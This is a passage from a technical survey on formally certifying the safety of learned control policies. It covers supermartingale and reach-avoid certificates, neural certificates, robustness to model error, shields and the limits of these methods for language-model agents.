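Softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly 0, so a check like VerSAILLE's, which forbids certain actions, fails in every state where any action is forbidden. The averaged form of the one-step test can still succeed, but the probability of the worse action may have to be very small. Suppose the robot follows the learned policy everywhere except at distance 5, where it takes a fast step with probability p. A fast step there has the value 0.5345 and a slow one 0.39984, so the average stays at or below 0.4 only if p is at most about 0.0012.

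The exponentials in softmax seem to put this condition out of reach of verifiers that handle only linear constraints. With two actions, however, p depends only on the difference between the scores:

```
p ≤ 0.0012   if   (score of slow) − (score of fast)  ≥  6.73
```

The condition on the right is linear, so a standard verifier can check it. It is still sufficient with more than two actions, because each additional action only lowers p. If the agent always took the highest-scoring action instead of sampling, its choice would no longer be random. But that is a different policy from the one that acted during training, and a proof about one does not cover the other.

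## What can certify a neural policy over continuous states?

The theorem of Batz and colleagues does not cover systems with continuous states, such as a robot whose step length varies continuously. For these systems, a proof method from probability theory applies the same inequality as Park induction to one fixed policy.

### Superinvariants as supermartingales

Once the policy is fixed, the loop has no open choices. If I is a superinvariant of this loop, its values along a random run form a sequence of non-negative numbers X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on. Given everything that has happened so far, the expected next number is at most the current one. Such a sequence is called a non-negative supermartingale. The standard example is the fortune of a gambler who is offered no favourable bets and cannot borrow.

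A supermartingale certificate is a function of the state that produces such a sequence. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses these certificates to verify probabilistic programs. Its certificate is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise in expectation anywhere else, so the certificate's value in a state is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there. If we end the program as soon as it enters an unsafe state, these are the conditions for a superinvariant whose postexpectation is 1 for unsafe states and 0 otherwise.

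The bound follows from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. For a non-negative supermartingale that starts at X₀, and any λ above 0,

```
probability that some Xₜ is at least λ   ≤   X₀ / λ
```

To prove this, we freeze the sequence at the first value that is at least λ. The frozen sequence still does not rise in expectation, so its expected value after n steps is at most X₀. Let q be the probability that it has reached λ by then. The runs that have reached λ contribute at least λ × q to the expected value, and the others contribute at least 0, so λ × q ≤ X₀. This holds for every n, and therefore also in the limit. A gambler who starts with 1 euro has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding 100 euros, whatever betting system they use.

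Park induction bounds the value at the end of a run, while Ville's inequality covers every moment of a run, even an endless one, so it suits controllers that run indefinitely.

### Reaching a target as well

A safety bound alone permits a robot that never moves. A reach-avoid specification also requires progress: the system must reach a target without entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for this, the reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a continuous function V that satisfies four conditions for some fixed ε above 0:

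| Where | Condition |
|---|---|
| every state | V ≥ 0 |
| initial states | V ≤ 1 |
| unsafe states | V ≥ 1/(1 − p) |
| states outside the target with V below 1/(1 − p) | expected next V ≤ V − ε |

For p = 0.99, V must be at least 100 in unsafe states. It starts at 1 or less, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 100 with probability at most 0.01. The last condition makes V fall by at least ε per step on average until the run reaches the target or V reaches 100. Since V can't be negative, this takes at most 1/ε steps on average. In at least 99% of runs V never reaches 100, so those runs reach the target safely.

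The waiting robot fails the last condition, because standing still leaves V unchanged. The backward calculation needed a separate proof of termination to give a lower bound on success, whereas here ε provides it. If there is no target and ε is 0, the definition reduces to the stochastic barrier function, an older certificate for safety alone.

The robot that hurries at the end has a certificate of this kind. Its cap of 0.4 on failure corresponds to p = 0.6 and a level of 2.5. Dividing its failure probabilities by 0.4 gives 2.5 for a failed robot and 0.9996 at distance 5. These values stay constant in expectation. To make them decrease, we add 0.00008 for each unit of distance remaining. Every step then lowers the expected value by at least 0.00008, and the value at distance 5 stays just below 1.

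### Training a certificate

For most continuous systems, nobody can write V down. Žikelić and colleagues therefore represent it as a neural network. They assume that the state region is bounded and that a known function f computes the next state from the current state, the action and random noise with a known distribution. Their procedure alternates between a learner and a verifier:

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in unsafe states.
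2. The software lays a grid over the state region and takes its points as the first training examples.
3. The learner trains V, and usually the policy too, to reduce violations of the conditions at these points. It estimates expected values from random noise samples and penalizes networks whose output changes steeply.
4. The verifier checks the conditions for the whole region, including the states between grid points.
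5. If the check succeeds, the policy has its guarantee. If not, the verifier adds the points where it failed to the training examples, refines the grid, and returns to step 3. If time runs out, the result is "unknown".

As in the search for piecewise linear invariants, only the verifier's check counts, so errors in the learner's estimates do not endanger the guarantee.

Between grid points, the verifier relies on Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance δ changes its output by at most L × δ. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be the constants of the certificate, the policy and f. Moving the state by δ changes the action by at most L_π × δ, so the combined input to f changes by at most (L_π + 1) × δ. The next state then changes by at most L_f times that amount, and V at the next state by L_V times as much again. V at the current state also changes, by at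 most L_V × δ. Together these changes are at most K × δ, where

```
K  =  L_V × (L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1)
```

If every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point, it is enough to check at each relevant grid point that

```
expected next V  <  V − τ × K
```

For example, if L_f = L_π = 1 and L_V = 50, then K is 150. A spacing of τ = 0.001 then requires the expected value to fall by more than 0.15 at each grid point. The verifier bounds the expected value from above by dividing the noise range into small cells and using the largest possible V in each, much like the upper Riemann sums for continuous programs. It checks the conditions on initial and unsafe states using interval arithmetic on each grid cell.

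The argument fails for a policy that jumps from one action to another, because such a policy has no Lipschitz constant. This excludes a network that picks the highest-scoring of several discrete actions, such as fast or slow. Abate, Edwards and colleagues avoid this restriction by checking the certificate with an SMT solver instead of a grid, so the program may contain jumps. On existing benchmarks, the variant of their method that uses the program text in training gave bounds tighter than or comparable to those from linear certificates. However, SMT solvers cannot handle large networks.

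### Which policy receives the guarantee?

Žikelić and colleagues tested their procedure on three tasks, with a limit of three hours per run. They compared it with an older type of certificate that is trained only to prove that the system reaches the target. They calculated a safety bound from this older certificate after training.

| Task | Older certificate | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
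| linear system with two state variables | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% |

The learner could change the policy in these runs. In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues gave each policy 20 rounds of initial training instead of 100. They could not certify these policies on any of the three tasks without changing them. When the learner could change the policy, the procedure certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum.

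A failed search, like a failed one-step test, proves nothing, so the original policies may have been safe. The procedure can in principle certify an existing agent's policy without changing it, but its successes here were on policies it had modified to make them certifiable. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) also trains certificate and policy together, for systems that evolve in continuous time. It explains that existing deep policies often fall short of a high reach-avoid probability, and that a failed certification gives little guidance on how to retrain them.

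### Why high probabilities need steep certificates

A bound of 90% is too low for most safety-critical uses, since it allows one run in ten to fail. Higher bounds are hard to verify this way because V has to climb from at most 1 in the initial states to at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe ones. If the closest initial and unsafe states are a distance D apart, then

```
L_V  ≥  (1/(1 − p) − 1) / D
```

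For p = 0.999999 and D = 1, L_V is at least 999,999. In an initial state, V is at most 1 and cannot become negative, so its expected value can fall by at most 1. The required margin τ × K must therefore be below 1, so the grid spacing there must be below one millionth. In two dimensions, a grid this fine has on the order of 10¹² points per unit of area.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, solve this problem by training a network to represent the logarithm of V. The network's output must be at most 0 in initial states and at least log(1/(1 − p)) in unsafe ones:

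| p | Required V in unsafe states | Required logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 |

The exponential of such a network is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, so the proof with Ville's inequality still applies. The condition on expected values becomes

```
log(expected value of exp(next output))  <  output − τ × K
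```

at each grid point, where K now comes from the flatter logarithmic network. (This K omits the final "+ 1" in the earlier formula, because interval arithmetic covers the change at the current state.) Subtracting τ × K from a logarithm reduces V by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. In one of the paper's examples, p is 0.9999 and the output is 5, so V is about 148. The example's results correspond to K = 20 and a spacing of 0.001. The logarithmic check then requires the expected next V to be below 145.5. The ordinary check would require it to be below −51.6, which is impossible for a non-negative function, and would need a grid more than 60 times finer in each dimension to match.

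The paper also tightens the bounds on Lipschitz constants. Computing a network's smallest Lipschitz constant is intractable, so verifiers use upper bounds, and a loose bound requires more grid points than necessary. The usual bound multiplies one number per layer, which ignores that some neurons affect the output less than others. For a small network in the paper, this product is 10. Weighting each neuron by its influence on later layers reduces the bound to 6, and rewriting relu(x) as x/2 + |x|/2 reduces it to 4. Checking the cases by hand shows that 4 is the exact constant for this network.

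### The 99.9999% result

Badings and colleagues ran each task with ten random seeds on a server with a high-end graphics card. They counted a bound as verified if at least eight runs finished within 30 minutes, except in the preliminary four-dimensional test.

| Task | State dimensions | Highest verified bound | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 seconds |
| linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 seconds |
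| pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 seconds |
| preliminary test | 4 | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 runs | up to 90 minutes |

Without either improvement, the same software reached 99.9% on the easier linear system and 80% on the pendulum and collision avoidance. It could not verify even 80% on the harder layout. With both improvements, the bound hardly affected the time on the easier linear system, which took 47 seconds at 80% and 42 seconds at 99.9999%.

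The policies were trained with standard reinforcement learning, with a penalty on large Lipschitz constants in the main experiments. Badings and colleagues then tried four other training algorithms without this penalty. Most of these policies also led to a 99.9999% certificate, but no single group of settings worked for every task. As in the earlier work, the learner updated the policy during certification, so these results show that a certified policy can be found near a trained one, but not that the trained policy was already that safe.

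The number of dimensions is the main limit. A grid with 1,000 points per axis has a million points in two dimensions, a billion in three and a trillion in four, and a policy that acts on camera images has thousands of input dimensions. Badings and colleagues save work by refining only the cells where the check fails and refinement could help, but half of their runs in four dimensions still failed.

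### Requirements that never end

A reach-avoid specification is settled once the system reaches its target. Other requirements continue forever, such as a delivery robot's need to keep returning to its charger. Engineers write such requirements in linear temporal logic, using operators like "always", "eventually" and "infinitely often". The original synthesis method does not cover these requirements.

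Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, gave the first certificate that covers the whole logic. They translate a requirement into pairs of regions A and B. A run satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. For each pair, they need a non-negative function that

- falls by at least a fixed amount in expectation in states in A but outside B,
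- may rise in B, by at most a fixed amount in expectation,
- does not rise in expectation anywhere else.

If a run kept visiting A forever but eventually stopped visiting B, the function would keep falling without recovering, which is impossible for a non-negative function. For the delivery robot, A contains every state and B is the charger. If the expected number of steps until the next visit to the charger has an upper limit, that number can serve as the certificate. It falls by 1 with each step and rises when the robot leaves the charger. More complicated requirements need a small automaton that tracks how much of the requirement the run has completed. The automaton's state becomes part of the system's state, as a shield's risk budget does.

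These certificates prove only that a requirement holds with probability 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extends them to prove that a requirement holds with probability at least p by combining two functions. One shows that the system stays within a safe region with probability at least p, and the other shows that any run that stays there meets the requirement.

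In their running example, a number x starts between 2 and 3, and each step adds a random amount between −2 and 1. If x ever exceeds 100, it stops changing. The requirement is that x is at or below 0 infinitely often. For the first function we can use x − 100, which starts at −97 or less, falls by 0.5 per step on average, and has steps that vary over a range of 3. The theorem's bound on the probability that it ever reaches 0 is

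```
exp(8 × (−97) × 0.5 / 3²)   ≈   2 × 10⁻¹⁹
```

While x is between 0 and 100, it tends to fall, so it keeps returning to 0 or below. The requirement therefore holds with probability extremely close to 1. The bound on the probability of violating it is much smaller than Ville's inequality would give for the same distance, because it also uses the steady fall and the limited step size.

In the same year, *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) computed both upper and lower bounds for such requirements. Instead of training networks, both papers use a solver to find the coefficients of polynomials of a chosen degree. Henzinger and colleagues tested their method on random walks.

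### Systems that no simple certificate covers

A casino example shows that a true requirement can lack a certificate of the 2024 type. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets 1 dollar per round on a fair coin, with unlimited credit. Once the gambler is in debt, the coin becomes slightly unfavourable. The requirement is that the gambler eventually stays in debt forever. This happens with probability 1, but the expected number of rounds before the first debt is infinite. Kura and Unno (2025) proved in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* that a certificate of the 2024 type exists only if the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is finite. Here A is the set of states without debt and B is empty, so this is the expected total number of rounds without debt, which is infinite.

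Kura and Unno also defined more powerful certificates, including one that covers every requirement that holds with probability 1, but it is hard to find automatically because it assigns each state a probability distribution instead of a number. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, 2026) presents number-valued certificates that also cover all such requirements, if the states are countable. For requirements that hold with a lower probability, these certificates can prove a bound as close as desired to the true probability. Like the completeness theorem of Batz and colleagues, this result does not show how to find the certificate.

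The line of work continues with *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026).

### Value functions as certificates

The theorems of Abate and colleagues on value functions cover the whole of temporal logic. The certificate is a constant minus the policy's value function. In the simplest case, the agent earns a reward of 1 per step once it has reached a region that it never leaves, and the constant is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the constant is 10. An agent exactly ten steps from the region has a value of 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.49. One step later its value is about 3.87, so the certificate has fallen from 6.51 to 6.13.

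For more complicated requirements, this design rewards visits to B and to states from which the run will never visit A or B again. Those states are usually hard to identify. A second design needs only the requirement. It rewards visits to B, penalizes visits to A outside B, and discounts only in these states. Both designs need an upper limit on the average time the policy takes to make progress.

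The experiments used a 20 × 20 grid with walls, in which each move goes sideways one time in three. For each of eight requirements, Abate and colleagues compared a policy that always meets it with one that sometimes fails. All the certificates for the good policies passed the check and all those for the bad policies failed, in agreement with the model checker PRISM. The value functions were exact solutions of the equations, so the experiments did not test learned ones. PRISM can also check the policies directly, without a certificate, in a finite world of this size.

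The theorems cover continuous states, but there a network would have to approximate the value function, and its errors could easily invalidate the certificate. In the example with γ = 0.9, the certificate of an agent 100 steps from its region falls by only about 0.00003 per step. A network error of 0.001 could make it rise instead. We could then conclude nothing about the policy from a failed check, although a successful one would still be valid.

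The restriction to probability 1 is more serious for safety. A policy that succeeds 99.9999% of the time cannot have such a certificate, and few policies in a noisy world do better. The proof also requires a set of states that the policy never leaves, and finding one is a separate problem.

### Comparison with invariants for programs

The invariant 1 − 0.95^d is easy to read because it fits on one line and shows that the robot has to survive d slow steps. It also covers every distance. A certificate network from Badings and colleagues has three hidden layers of 128 neurons and about 33,500 parameters, even for a task with two state variables. We can plot it in two dimensions, but we learn nothing from reading its formula, and it covers only one policy in one bounded region. Low-degree polynomial certificates are easier to read than the network.

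**Automation.** The neural method is clearly more automated than Caesar. Caesar's loop rules require the user to supply a formula, but the neural method doesn't, and it automatically uses counterexamples to improve its next attempt. Users still have to choose training settings, and they get no answer if the method times out.

An invariant for a program can cover infinitely many states, and the difficulty of checking it depends more on the formulas than on the number of states. Invariants work best when the program has a regular structure that a short formula can express. The neural method doesn't need such a formula, but its grid currently limits it to about three dimensions. Neither approach has certified a large neural policy with high-dimensional inputs.

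Both methods assume that the model and the definition of harm are correct. For a program, we must also trust the verifier, its SMT solver and any axioms the user adds. For a neural certificate, we must trust the Lipschitz constants, the interval arithmetic and the code that covers the grid. A strict guarantee also needs a proof that the margin at each grid point exceeds the rounding error. In either case, we don't need to trust the training code or the original policy.

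## What is a certificate worth when the model of the world is wrong?

Every bound so far is a theorem about a model. The proof that the learned robot policy fails with probability at most 0.39984 from distance 5 assumes that a slow step fails with probability 0.05. If the floor is more slippery and the true probability is 0.08, the same policy fails with probability 1 − 0.92³ × 0.7, or about 0.455. That exceeds the robot's cap of 0.4, even though the theorem is still true of the model.

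A much smaller error would also put this policy over the cap, because it has almost no margin. It exceeds the cap if a slow step fails with probability 0.0501, and estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.0001 would take nearly 5 million recorded steps. The policy that always goes slowly stays within the cap even on the slippery floor, where its failure probability rises from 0.226 to 0.341.

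### How errors add up over a run

Suppose that, for every state and action, the model and the world differ by at most δ in the probability of any set of next states. For the robot's slow step, δ is 0.03. Let I be a superinvariant with values between 0 and 1. Moving a share δ of the probability to other next states changes the expected next value of I by at most δ. In the model this expected value never rises, so in the world it rises by at most δ per step. Therefore:

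```
real harm within n steps   ≤   certified harm  +  n × δ
```

The learned policy takes three slow steps, and we assume the model is right about the fast one. The corrected bound is 0.39984 + 3 × 0.03, or about 0.490, which is above the true 0.455. The bound is loose because extra failures only matter in runs that are still going and would otherwise have succeeded. Counting only those runs, the three steps add about 0.019, 0.018 and 0.018, which gives exactly 0.455. For the policy that always goes slowly, the simple correction gives 0.226 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.376, so this policy provably meets the cap on the slippery floor too.

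The correction becomes useless over long runs. With δ = 0.001 it adds 1 after 1,000 steps, and no probability exceeds 1. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces part of the problem to double counting. A run that has departed from the model can't depart from it again, but the linear formula counts a new departure at every step. The paper instead tracks the overlap between the two distributions. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of that overlap, so the total error after n steps is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For δ = 0.001 this bound is 0.632 after 1,000 steps and 0.993 after 5,000.

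The difference is larger for discounted rewards, the usual measure in reinforcement learning. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 in total. For δ = 0.02, the older bound on the error in a policy's value is 198, while Lobel and Parr's is 66.4. They also prove that no general bound can be tighter, using an example in which one model stays in a good state forever and the other leaves it with probability δ at each step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that further progress must therefore come from how people train models.

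A certificate with a margin can avoid the accumulation. If its expected value falls by at least ε per step in the model, and its values span a range of B, the error reduces that fall by at most δ × B. As long as δ × B is below ε, the certificate also holds in the world, for runs of any length. But the strongest certificates have the largest range. A reach-avoid certificate for 99.9999%, for example, has values of at least 1,000,000 in unsafe states. If the model omits a one-in-a-million chance per step of entering an unsafe state, the true expected next value is about 1 higher than the model predicts, which cancels the largest possible fall from an initial state.

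### Unknown probabilities as a hostile choice

If we know a range for a probability, we can put the range into the program. Batz and colleagues mention that nondeterministic choice can stand for an uncontrollable adversary, and Morgan's example of a device with manufacturing tolerances used it in this way. Suppose a slow step fails with a probability somewhere between 0.02 and 0.08:

```
slow step:   d := d − 1;
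             if (⊔) { fail with probability 0.02 }
             else   { fail with probability 0.08 }
```

The symbol ⊔ selects the branch with more expected harm. Checking the two extremes is enough because the expected value is linear between them. For the learned policy, the backward pass now gives 0.3, 0.356, 0.408 and 0.455 at distances 2 to 5, so the calculation correctly rejects it. If we leave the agent's choice open and resolve it demonically, we get the policy that always goes slowly, whose worst-case failure probability is 0.341.

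Uncertainty can also change which action the calculation selects. If all we know about a slow step is that it fails with probability at most 0.17, the probability that at least one of two slow steps fails could be as high as 0.311. A single fast step fails with probability 0.3, so the calculation selects the fast step, even if the slow ones are actually much safer.

A robust MDP has a set of possible next-state distributions for every state and action. An interval MDP is a robust MDP in which each set is defined by separate ranges for the individual probabilities. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) gives the usual definitions, in which "nature" picks the worst distribution from each set. Most methods assume rectangularity, meaning that nature's pick in one state does not restrict its pick in another.

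This assumption loosens the bound when one unknown quantity affects several steps in opposite ways. Suppose the robot takes one slow step with the wind and one against it, and these fail with probabilities 0.05 + x and 0.05 − x, where x is unknown but lies between −0.03 and 0.03. Whatever x is, the robot fails with probability at most 0.0984. Separate intervals allow both steps to fail with probability 0.08, as if the wind blew the wrong way both times, and this raises the bound to 0.1536. The bound for the slippery floor stays tight, because 0.08 is the worst value at every step.

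### Certificates from samples

When neither the probabilities nor ranges for them are known, they have to come from data. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, ask whether software can find or check a certificate from samples alone. The policy is fixed, the MDP is finite, and the software can take steps and see where they lead, but not their probabilities. The policy must reach a target with probability 1 from every state. The certificate is a ranking supermartingale, a non-negative function whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount per step outside the target.

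Any number of samples calculated only from the number of states and actions and the desired confidence can provably be too few, because some transitions are rare. If the only way out of a room opens with probability ε at each step, seeing it open at least once with 95% probability takes about 3,000 steps for ε = 0.001 and 3 million for ε = 0.000001. Until it opens, the data look the same as data from a room with no exit.

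Their example, which is essentially this room, leaves a small gap because a learner could guess a valid certificate without having seen the exit. The function that is 1 inside and 0 outside is valid for every ε above 0, though the learner could not verify the guess. Adding a second room closes the gap. Suppose the agent alternates between rooms A and B, one of which has a rare exit. A valid certificate must be higher in the room without the exit, and the learner cannot tell which room that is until the exit appears in the samples.

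Certification becomes possible if we know a number p_min such that every transition that can happen at all has at least that probability. The construction has three steps:

1. Estimate all transition probabilities from samples.
2. In the estimated model, compute the expected number of steps to the target from every state. This number falls by exactly 1 per step in expectation, so it is a certificate for the model.
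3. Let B be the largest of these numbers and η the sum of all errors in the estimated probabilities. In the real MDP the certificate still falls by at least 1 − B × η, so it is valid if η is below 1/B.

p_min puts a limit on B in advance. Let D be the number of steps on the shortest route to the target from the worst starting state. The required number of samples is polynomial in the number of states and actions and in D × (2/p_min)^D. For p_min = 0.1, this expression is 16 million for D = 5 and about 10¹⁴ for D = 10. The learner doesn't know D either, and can only assume that it is less than the number of states. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether the number of samples has to grow exponentially with D.

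Their experiments suggest that the condition on η is much stricter than it needs to be. They compared the guaranteed fall per step with the smallest actual fall on seven benchmarks, of which these are four:

| Benchmark | B | Guaranteed fall, 1 − B × η | Smallest actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| grid world | 5.0 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| chain of states | 15.7 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| cycle, forward probability 0.01 | 200 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
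| sparse model with 100 states | 10,667 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

The certificate was valid on all seven benchmarks, but the guarantee failed on three of them. In practice, the user sees only the third column. For the tests, Akshay and colleagues slightly perturbed a model, with a total error of at most 0.02, and treated the perturbed version as the real MDP. The tests involved no sampling, so they left out the most demanding step, which is getting that close to the real MDP from data.

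### When part of the world changes

A certificate can also become outdated when the system changes. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how to keep part of a reach-avoid guarantee after such a change without retraining anything. The user must know in which states the system may now behave differently, but not what the new behaviour is.

The method finds the certificate's smallest value m in the changed region. The certificate starts at 1 or less, so by Ville's inequality a run enters the region with probability at most 1/m. If we count every such run as a failure, then

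```
new guarantee  =  the smaller of   (old guarantee)   and   1 − 1/m
```

If m is below 1, no guarantee remains. Lutz and colleagues prove that the same certificate cannot support a higher figure without further assumptions, because the change might freeze the system and stop the certificate's value from falling.

In their example, a robot drives between two rooms of a warehouse with a guarantee of 0.88. An obstacle then appears in a third room, where the certificate's smallest value is about 3.3, and the guarantee drops to 0.70. The robot had no reason to enter that room, so the guarantee drops because the certificate is lower there than it has to be. For our robot on its straight path, a wet patch at distance 3 would leave no guarantee, because every run that gets that far has to cross it.

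Lutz and colleagues tested 63 combinations of a task and a changed room. Training a new certificate from scratch took 919 seconds on average, and VeRecycle was about a thousand times faster. Where the original certificate was low only in the start and target rooms, the reclaimed guarantee averaged 0.65, compared with 0.53 for the new certificates. With looser certificates, using the old certificate as a starting point for more training worked better but took much longer.

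VeRecycle is most useful when a route consists of several separately certified policies. After a spill in room 2, the original route through that room had no guarantee left. A shortest-path search over the reclaimed guarantees found another route whose four parts had guarantees of 0.88, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.62, or about 0.34 overall. Averaged over seven possible changes, the best route had a guarantee of 0.38 with VeRecycle, 0.42 with old certificates that were trained further and 0.20 with new certificates.

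### Shields that learn their model

A shield can collect data while it protects the agent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts with a simple backup controller and a region in which this controller is certain to keep the system safe. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, learns how the system moves. Before each action, the shield predicts what happens if the agent takes that action and the backup controller then takes over. It permits the action if the predicted states, with their uncertainty, all stay safe and end in the backup controller's safe region. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

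Each check may be wrong with a small probability, and these probabilities add up over a run. If the error probability is at most 10⁻⁴ per step, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 0.9. The theorem doesn't assume that the model is correct, but it does assume that the Gaussian process does not underestimate its errors.

Goodall and Belardinelli measured a safety probability of 1.000 at the end of training in all ten test environments. Violations occurred early in training because the model was not yet accurate. In the hardest environment, a hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted and the perfect score was due to the backup controller.

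In *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli drop the requirement for a ready-made backup controller and train one alongside the agent. Their shield can use a known model, estimate one from visit counts, or learn the risk of each action directly. For the estimated model they prove a guarantee with the linear error bound from above. If the shield looks H steps ahead and may misjudge the risk by ε′, the error per step must be at most ε′/H. This requires a number of visits to every state-action pair that is proportional to

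```
(H / ε′)²  ×  (number of states)  ×  log(number of state-action pairs / failure probability)
```

In a task with 100 states, 4 actions and runs of 10 steps, a total risk of 0.01 allows a risk of 0.001 per step. With H = 10 and 99% confidence, the expression is about 10¹¹. The condition also applies to the dangerous actions, so the agent has to take them many times before the guarantee against them takes effect.

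The shields did well with far less data. On a bridge-crossing task that required a safety probability of 0.99, the version with an estimated model reached 0.985 ± 0.012, so it may or may not have met the requirement. Even the version with a known model, for which the proof is complete, measured 0.951 ± 0.009 on a task that required 0.96. Goodall and Belardinelli also used a neural world model to shield an agent in the video game Seaquest, where the agent had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The violation rate fell from 17.9 to 2.5 per 10,000, but nobody has proved that this world model is accurate enough for the theorem to apply.

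### Proofs and confidence levels

A proof covers every run that the model allows, but somebody still has to justify the model. A statistical guarantee gives a bound and a confidence level, such as "harm at most 0.4, with 99% confidence". The 99% means that if we repeated the whole data collection many times, at most 1% of the repetitions would produce a false bound.

The two kinds of guarantee combine easily. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recorded slow steps failed. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, the true failure rate is below 0.097 with 98.8% confidence. If we use 0.097 as the upper end of the interval, the backward pass proves that the always-slow policy fails with probability at most 0.3996 from distance 5. The proof adds no uncertainty, so this bound holds with the same 98.8% confidence.

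We could also skip the model and count failures in complete runs. If 18 of 80 runs from distance 5 fail, the same inequality gives 99% confidence that the policy meets the cap. This takes less data, but it covers only one policy from one starting point, while the recorded steps support a bound for any distance and any policy that uses slow steps. Counting also takes many runs when failures are rare. We need about 3 million runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails. Badings and colleagues' software proved that bound in minutes, but only because it had the exact dynamics and noise distribution.

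| Guarantee | Evidence it needs | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| proof for one model | every transition probability | any error larger than the margin |
| proof for an interval model | a range for every probability | a true value outside its range |
| VeRecycle | an old certificate and the location of the change | a change somewhere else |
| certificate from a learned model | many samples of every transition, and p_min | an unlucky sample, or a transition rarer than p_min |
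| test runs | complete runs of the final policy | an unlucky sample, or different conditions in use |

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, build certificates from test runs. They fit a strict and a lenient boundary around the states from which sampled runs stayed safe, each with a stated violation rate and confidence. A generative network then produces new training situations from the gap between the two, where the policy's safety is least certain. They need no transition probabilities, but they assume that training and deployment runs have the same distribution. They call this assumption "trivial", although their introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the main obstacles to safety. More samples from training cannot test the assumption, because a robot trained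 on dry floors could pass any number of runs there and still break its cap on a wet floor.

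## Does any of this reach agents built on language models?

A language-model agent acts by writing text. Software around the model turns some of that text into tool calls, such as editing a file or booking a flight, and adds the results to the conversation before the model writes again. Such an agent lacks nearly everything the calculation for the robot started from:

| Ingredient | Robot | Agent that edits a company's files |
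|---|---|---|
| state | remaining distance, and whether it has failed | the whole conversation, plus every file and system the agent can reach |
| transition probabilities | 0.05 and 0.3 | unknown for websites, colleagues and other programs |
| harm | f = 1 | "damaged data", which somebody still has to define |
| policy | one action per distance | depends on every earlier word, and usually on random sampling |

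Adding the conversation to the state makes the policy memoryless, as with recurrent networks, but there are far too many conversations to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰ possible messages of ten tokens.

### Language models in small worlds

An exact check is possible if the task is tiny and the model's input is only the current state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends COOL-MC to do this. The software describes a state in a prompt, and a parser extracts an action from the language model's answer. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always gets the same answer. COOL-MC then builds the Markov chain and Storm computes the probability of harm, as for any other policy.

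They tested five small open models and compared them with networks trained by reinforcement learning:

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent on the frozen lake falls in | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

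Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading because its agent, like the robot that waits, avoids harm but never reaches the goal. Its Markov chain has only four states, and on this map the only possible policy with so few states is to keep going up from the top row, sliding along the edge forever.

These models were small even in 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The limits of the method matter more. Each result covers one model with one prompt, one parser and one set of seeds, and rewording the prompt creates a different policy. Checking an agent that samples its answers would require the probability of every action, which the software that ran the models did not provide. Querying a language model in every state is also slow. DeepSeek took more than four hours on the lake, which has only 17 states. A language model can instead write a small policy network,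 as in Gross's experiments, so that the checked policy runs without the language model.

### Learning a Markov chain from recorded runs

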